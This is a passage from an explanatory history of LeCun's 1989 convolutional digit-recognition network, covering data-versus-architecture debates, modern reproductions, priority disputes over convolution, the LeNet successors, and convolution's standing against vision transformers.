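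The amount of training data had a much larger effect. The best networks, trained on the largest sets, misread 4 percent of the digits and 5 percent of the letters. One person who read the same test digits got 3.4 percent wrong, largely because of flaws in the program that cut them apart. Martin and Pittman advised developers to spend their limited resources on a large, representative training set instead of on trying many network designs. They also questioned the practical relevance of Baum and Haussler's theory. By its estimates, their largest networks would need about a million examples to get below 10 percent error, but about 5,000 were enough. They suggested that the theory covers the worst case over all possible tasks, and that gradient descent tries only a small fraction of the functions a network could represent.

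The amount of data can explain at most part of the difference between this and the Bell Labs result. Built-in knowledge should help most when examples are scarce, and Bell Labs had 7,291 training digits, about a fifth of Martin and Pittman's largest set. But Martin and Pittman considered anything from about a thousand to tens of thousands of examples sufficient. They also found that structure made little difference for letters, which had 26 classes and at most about 6,300 training examples.

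Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a small effect. The 1989 network read 95.0 percent of the test digits correctly, and the fully connected one read 91.9 percent. That gap looks small on a graph that runs from 50 to 100 percent correct, like Martin and Pittman's, but the 1989 network made 38 percent fewer errors. Martin and Pittman's best digit networks were also within 0.6 points of the human reader, so a better design had little room to show an advantage. There was more room on the postal digits, where the fully connected network's error rate was more than five points above the human rate.

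Martin and Pittman also stopped training when the error on the training set reached 2 to 3 percent, which limits how much a large network can memorize, whereas the Bell Labs group trained the 1989 network down to 0.14 percent. If the Bell Labs group trained its fully connected network for about as long, memorization could have hurt that network more than it hurt Martin and Pittman's. But Martin and Pittman write that they saw no sign of this problem when they trained for longer on large sets.

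The tasks don't seem different enough to explain the disagreement. Both groups used real handwriting that a program had already cut apart and scaled, so neither network had to find a digit in a larger image. Martin and Pittman agreed that weight sharing helps when position varies, and they saw other advantages, such as simpler feature detectors that a network could repeat across a larger image. Their kernels, like the templates of 1988, came to detect lines and edges at particular angles.

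The evidence suggests that, with several thousand examples, the structure of the 1989 network removed a substantial share of the errors, but more data might have done the same for a plainer network. Training both kinds of network on both collections, with the same stopping rule, would have been a much better test.

### Karpathy's reproduction and later ones

Karpathy wrote his 2022 version of the network in PyTorch, trained it on 7,291 MNIST digits and tested it on another 2,007, all shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, nearly 3,000 times faster than in 1989. The network misclassified 82 test digits, or 4.09 percent.

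He then added later training methods one at a time, keeping each change as he went on, and separately tried a larger training set.

| Version | Training images | Passes | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the 1989 method | 7,291 | 23 | 4.09% |
| Cross-entropy error, no tanh on the outputs | 7,291 | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW | 7,291 | 23 | 3.59% |
| Randomly shifted images | 7,291 | 60 | 2.19% |
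| Dropout and a simpler squashing function | 7,291 | 80 | 1.59% |
| Close to the 1989 method, more data | 50,000 | 100 | 2.74% |
| Newer methods and more data | 50,000 | – | 1.25% |

Cross-entropy, now the usual error measure for classification, treats the outputs as probabilities. It let the network fit the training set perfectly but did not improve the test result. The AdamW training method adapts the step size for each weight, using its recent gradients instead of second derivatives. Dropout switches off random units during training, here a quarter of the inputs to H3, so that the network cannot depend too much on any one.

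Shifting the training images by up to one pixel produced the largest single improvement. The network's two-pixel steps make it sensitive to such shifts, and the shifted images supplied examples it had lacked.

More data also helped, as Martin and Pittman would have expected. With about seven times as many images and no newer methods, the error fell from 4.09 to 2.74 percent. Karpathy concluded that a larger training set would have effectively improved the 1989 system without slowing recognition. Training time would have been a serious obstacle, though, because a hundred passes through 50,000 images, or five million presentations, would have taken about three months on the Sun workstation. The network's structure still mattered in his experiments, where a small vision transformer, a more recent type of network, did not match the convolutional network with roughly the same number of parameters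 and computations.

Anyone who rebuilds the network has to guess some missing details, including the connections between H1 and H2 and the constants of the tanh. Karpathy suspected that the copy he read had lost a square root from the formula for the starting weights. With the square root, H1 weights would start as large as 0.48 instead of 0.096. He also used ordinary gradient descent instead of the second-derivative method. raphaelsenn, whose version dates from 2025, also lists the learning rate and the starting values of the biases as missing. *LeCun 1989 CNN*, an undated demonstration, does all its calculations in plain JavaScript, without a machine-learning library.

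| Version | Digits | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun and colleagues | Postal | 0.14% | 5.0% |
| Karpathy | MNIST | 0.62% | 4.09% |
| raphaelsenn | MNIST | 0.52% | 4.93% |
| *LeCun 1989 CNN* | MNIST | 0.86% | 4.19% |

The similar test errors show that the design works without the original software and that the unknown details are not critical. But because all three newer versions use MNIST, the test errors don't establish that anyone has reproduced the 5.0 percent result, and MNIST's neater digits could have made up for worse training. There is some reason to suspect this, because the original network fitted its training set more closely than any of the newer versions did, even though the postal digits include bad cuts and wrong labels. The original training method may have been better than its replacements, or one of the guessed details may be wrong.

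For the same reason, Karpathy's 1.59 percent does not mean that modern methods would have brought the postal error rate down that far. His figure is well below the 2.5 percent that Bromley and Sackinger got on the postal digits, and no training method can correct a wrong label in the test set. He also watched the test error while choosing changes, so his best error rates are probably slightly too low. The surviving copy of the postal digits would allow a more direct test, even if its preparation differs a little from the original.

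## Where the design came from and what followed

Almost every part of the 1989 network had appeared in earlier work. The Bell Labs group mainly contributed by combining the parts and testing the network on real mail. The dispute over who invented convolutional networks is largely about how much credit the group deserves for this.

### The parts and their origins

Local receptive fields came from biology. Around 1960, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found "simple" cells, which respond to a light or dark bar at one place, and "complex" cells, which respond to such a bar anywhere within a somewhat larger area (*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, 2020). In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun, Bottou and colleagues add that the perceptron,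 an early trainable network, had local connections at almost the same time.

Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, based a network he named the neocognitron on these findings. Its S-cells, modelled on simple cells, detect a pattern in a small patch, and all the S-cells in one map detect the same pattern. Each C-cell responds if any of several neighbouring S-cells does, so the pattern's exact position matters less. The neocognitron stacks several pairs of S-cell and C-cell layers, and most later convolutional networks have the same layout.

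The neocognitron, however, learned from patterns without labels, which Fukushima (1980) called "learning without a teacher" in *Neocognitron*. Fukushima reports that after many presentations, each pattern activated only one C-cell in the last layer, wherever the pattern appeared. With this method, the early layers learn patterns that occur often, whether or not these help to separate a 4 from a 9. LeNet-1 used backpropagation, which adjusts every layer according to the final error, and Le Cun and colleagues named this as the notable difference between the two networks.

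LeCun and his colleagues credited weight sharing to David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who described it in 1986 in the book chapter that made backpropagation popular. In one of the chapter's examples, a network learned to tell a T from a C, each drawn with five squares, at any position and in four orientations. Each hidden unit covered a 3 by 3 patch, and all the units shared the same weights. This was already a two-dimensional convolutional layer trained by backpropagation, although the network had only one such layer and the task was a toy problem.

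Alex Waibel, a German researcher working in Japan, applied the same idea to speech in 1987. His time-delay network moved its kernels along the time axis of a recording, so it could detect a sound even if the sound came slightly early or late. Hinton co-authored the longer paper on this network in March 1989. LeCun had been a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's laboratory before joining Bell Labs, so he probably knew of the work early.

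Wei Zhang, a Chinese researcher also working in Japan, presented a shift-invariant network for character recognition at a Japanese physics conference in 1988. His longer journal article, *Parallel distributed processing model with local space-invariant interconnections and its optical architecture* (1990), proposes a network whose local connections are the same at every position and are trained by backpropagation. Zhang and three colleagues wanted a design easy to build with optical hardware, and tested it in computer simulations on shifted and distorted patterns.

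| Date | Work | Input | Trained by backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 | Fukushima's neocognitron | Images | No |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | Small T and C patterns | Yes |
| 1987 | Waibel's time-delay network | Speech | Yes |
| 1988 | Zhang's shift-invariant network | Characters | Yes |
| 1989 | The 1989 network | Digits from real mail | Yes |

### The dispute over who was first

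Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on neural networks with memory, has argued the case for the earlier authors most persistently, though his account has changed. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) and *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), he credits LeCun's group with applying backpropagation to Fukushima's kind of layers in 1989. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), he gives the credit to Fukushima and Waibel, writes only that LeCun's team "contributed improvements", and does not mention Zhang in the section on convolutional networks. In a December 2025 revision, titled *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, he names Zhang's network as the first modern two-dimensional one trained by backpropagation.

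Zhang was first to present at a conference and to submit to a journal, but the Bell Labs group was first to publish in one. *Applied Optics* received Zhang's article on 13 April 1989, and *Neural Computation* received the Bell Labs paper in July. Zhang's article appeared in November 1990, about a year after the Bell Labs paper.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LeCun, sides with Fukushima and Zhang in *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun* and accuses LeCun of rarely mentioning his predecessors. Marcus relies heavily on Schmidhuber's documentation, so he adds little independent evidence. The accusation is too broad when applied to LeCun's papers. The LeNet-1 paper cites Fukushima and Rumelhart, and the 1998 paper discusses Hubel and Wiesel, the neocognitron and time-delay networks. The complaint is stronger for Zhang, whom the 1998 paper does not cite, according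 to Schmidhuber. But Zhang's 1988 paper was in Japanese with an English abstract, and nothing in the published record shows that the Bell Labs group knew of it in 1989.

Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*, published when it employed LeCun, credits him with developing the convolutional network at Bell Labs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the 1989 paper the first study to train such networks successfully by backpropagation, which is wrong unless "successfully" excludes Zhang's simulations and Waibel's speech network. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) wrongly describes LeCun's network as the first multilayered convolutional network, since the neocognitron had several layers a decade earlier.

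The Bell Labs group seems to have been the first to train a two-dimensional convolutional network on thousands of images from everyday use and measure its errors on separate images. Schmidhuber's detailed list contains no earlier example. This claim is limited to two-dimensional networks and images because Waibel had already trained his network on recorded speech. Fukushima has the best claim to the layered architecture, and Zhang's network is the earliest known to apply it to characters with backpropagation, unless the single layer of 1986 counts.

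### LeNet-1 and Optimal Brain Damage

Within months, the Bell Labs group had redesigned the network. The new version, LeNet-1, reduces the size of its feature maps in separate layers that average blocks of 2 by 2 units, and it has 2,578 free parameters instead of 9,760.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, describe the method that guided this reduction. It estimates how much the error E would rise if a weight w became zero. At the end of training, E is close to a minimum, so its slope is roughly zero and only the curvature h matters. Changing a weight by an amount d then raises E by about hd²/2. Deleting the weight changes it by −w, which gives its "saliency":

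s = hw²/2

A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.00125. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 1 has a saliency of 0.005, so deleting the smaller weight raises the error four times as much. The formula ignores interactions between weights, and its predictions became unreliable once the group had deleted about 30 percent of the weights. Still, deleting the weights with the lowest saliency first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first.

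The three authors first used the method as a guide for redesigning the network by hand. Charts of the saliencies in the 1989 network showed, to their surprise, that it could do without several large groups of parameters. They removed the second-to-last layer, H3, which roughly halved the number of parameters. The mean squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50 percent on the test set, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits. This suggests that H3 had mostly helped the network memorize its training examples.

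Further changes by hand led to LeNet-1. Its first layer has only four feature maps, with 26 parameters each. The next kernel layer has 512 parameters and twelve maps, each taking input from only one or two of the averaged maps. The output layer has 1,930 parameters, three quarters of the total, and the averaging layers have the remaining 32. The group then used Optimal Brain Damage to delete weights automatically. After retraining, the network performed almost as well with up to 1,500 of its parameters removed. Schmidhuber objects that the Ukrainian researcher Alexey Ivakhnenko had already pruned deep networks in 1971 and that the Bell Labs group did not cite him.

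LeNet-1 had to reject 9 percent of the handwritten test digits to reach 1 percent error on the rest, while the 1989 network had to reject 12.1 percent. The improvement may be partly due to LeNet-1's more flexible rejection rule and the printed digits added to its training set. Without rejection, the error rate fell only from 5.0 to about 4.6 percent, a difference of around ten digits that could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that LeNet-1 performed no worse with almost three quarters fewer parameters.

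### LeNet-5 and bank checks

LeNet-5, from the 1998 paper, is what most people mean by "LeNet". It takes a 32 by 32 image and has two kernel layers with 6 and 16 feature maps, each followed by an averaging layer. Three more layers, with 120, 84 and 10 units, produce the answer. It has 60,000 trainable parameters, 23 times as many as LeNet-1, and 97 percent of them are in the layers with 120 and 84 units. This increase is consistent with the earlier preference for small networks, because MNIST supplied about six times as many training images.

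The group drew a stylized 7 by 12 picture of each digit, and each of the ten output units measures how far the 84 values of the previous layer are from its picture. The answer is the digit with the smallest distance. This design helps little with single digits. It is more useful in longer text, because similar characters, such as the letter O and a zero, get similar codes, and a later program can use the context to choose between them.

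Reading a check also requires separating the characters, the step that caused about half of LeNet-1's errors. LeCun and his colleagues therefore had a program propose many possible cuts and a network score each resulting piece. A search then chose the sequence of pieces with the best total score. The network had to learn to reject badly cut pieces, because the right half of a 4 can look like a 1. They trained the parts of the system together to reduce errors in the final reading. The 1989 group had to accept whatever cuts the postal contractors made.

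NCR, a maker of banking equipment, sold the system. In the abstract of the 1998 paper, LeCun and colleagues write that the system reads several million checks a day, but in the introduction they put it at millions a month. Either figure would mean substantial use, but the two could differ by a factor of thirty.

The 1989 network is often confused with later LeNet networks. Wikipedia describes it as a prototype of LeNet-1, and raphaelsenn's re-implementation bears LeNet-1's name. But the 1989 network has 9,760 parameters and no averaging layers, so it is neither LeNet-1 nor LeNet-5. It also did not use MNIST, which came out only in the 1990s, although Schmidhuber implies that it did in his 2014 survey by crediting the 1989 work with introducing that collection.

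### The Postal Service and the patent

The 1989 network learned from digits on real mail, but the Bell Labs papers do not report that the Postal Service ever used it. The Postal Service may have tried the network without leaving a public record. LeCun and his colleagues thank the Postal Service and its contractors for supplying the digits, and the working system they describe is a personal computer with a video camera rather than a mail sorter. The commercial use they report in 1998 is NCR's check reading.

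AT&T expected the design to have commercial value. Denker, Howard, Jackel and LeCun applied for a US patent on 30 November 1989, and the patent office granted it as number 5,067,164 on 19 November 1991. AI Archaeology's *Bell Labs Filed a Patent in 1989 That Described Weight Sharing* lists AT&T and NCR Voyix, a successor of the check-reading company, as the patent's current owners. The patent does not help settle who came up with weight sharing first, because Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had published the idea three years before the application.

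### Why adoption stalled until 2012

Convolutional networks read checks in the 1990s, but most researchers in computer vision used other methods for another decade. One reason was the support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Its training problem has a single best solution, so the result does not depend on random starting weights. Its users also do not have to design layers.

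Support vector machines were also about as accurate on digits. *A Survey of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the lack of attention to LeNet-5's failure to beat them, but according to the 1998 abstract, convolutional networks outperformed every other technique. The 1998 tests on MNIST give both claims some support. LeNet-5 got 0.8 percent wrong when its training set included artificially distorted images, and the best support vector machine also got 0.8 percent wrong. A combination of three smaller convolutional networks got 0.7 percent wrong, but a lead of ten digits out of 10,000 gave other researchers little reason to switch.

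Photographs of everyday objects vary much more than digits, so convolutional networks had more to gain there but also needed more data and computing power. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built in 2012, has 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. They trained it on 1.2 million labeled photographs from a collection called ImageNet, going through the full set about 90 times. The network needs roughly 700 million multiplications per image, so this training would have taken more than 50,000 years at the speed of the 1989 Sun workstation.

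Graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once, made such training practical. Raschka's *Machine Learning FAQ* traces their use for convolutional networks to 2006. A fast graphics-processor version by Dan Cireşan and others in Schmidhuber's group won four image-recognition contests between May 2011 and September 2012, including one on traffic signs in which it made fewer errors than people. These wins began before AlexNet's, but AlexNet won on a much larger and more varied task. All five of its guesses were wrong for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

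Researchers had also doubted that backpropagation could train networks with many layers. In 1991, Sepp Hochreiter had shown that the error signal tends to shrink or grow exponentially as it passes back through the layers. AlexNet, which has eight layers with trainable weights, addressed this partly with an activation function that replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Unlike tanh, this function does not flatten out for large positive sums. Fukushima had used it in 1969.

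### Convolution beside transformers

The main alternative to convolution in vision today is the transformer, which came from language processing. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) describes a transformer that cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the size of the 1989 network's entire input. The same weights convert every patch into a list of numbers, which is equivalent to a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time. In each later layer, every patch receives a weighted average of information from all the patches, and the weights depend on what the patches contain. The network has to learn from examples that neighbouring patches tend to be related.

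That makes the amount of data important. With 9 million training images, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed, but with 90 million or more it did better. Karpathy's small transformer, trained on a few thousand digits, also did worse than the convolutional network. The amount of data a transformer needs also depends on how it is trained. Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Training data-efficient image transformers*, made transformers competitive with only the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs by varying the images heavily during training. They also trained their best version on a convolutional network's predictions.

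Convolutional networks can remain competitive when data is plentiful. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labeled images and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The best reached 90.4 percent accuracy, and overall they performed about as well as transformers trained with similar amounts of computing. Built-in locality and weight sharing seem to do little harm at that scale, though transformers have enough examples to manage without them.

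The largest vision systems nevertheless tend to be transformers, partly because the same design also handles text. Meta's *DINOv3* (2025), a general-purpose vision system, is built around a 7-billion-parameter transformer trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Meta also trained much smaller convolutional networks to reproduce the transformer's outputs, for use on devices with limited computing power.
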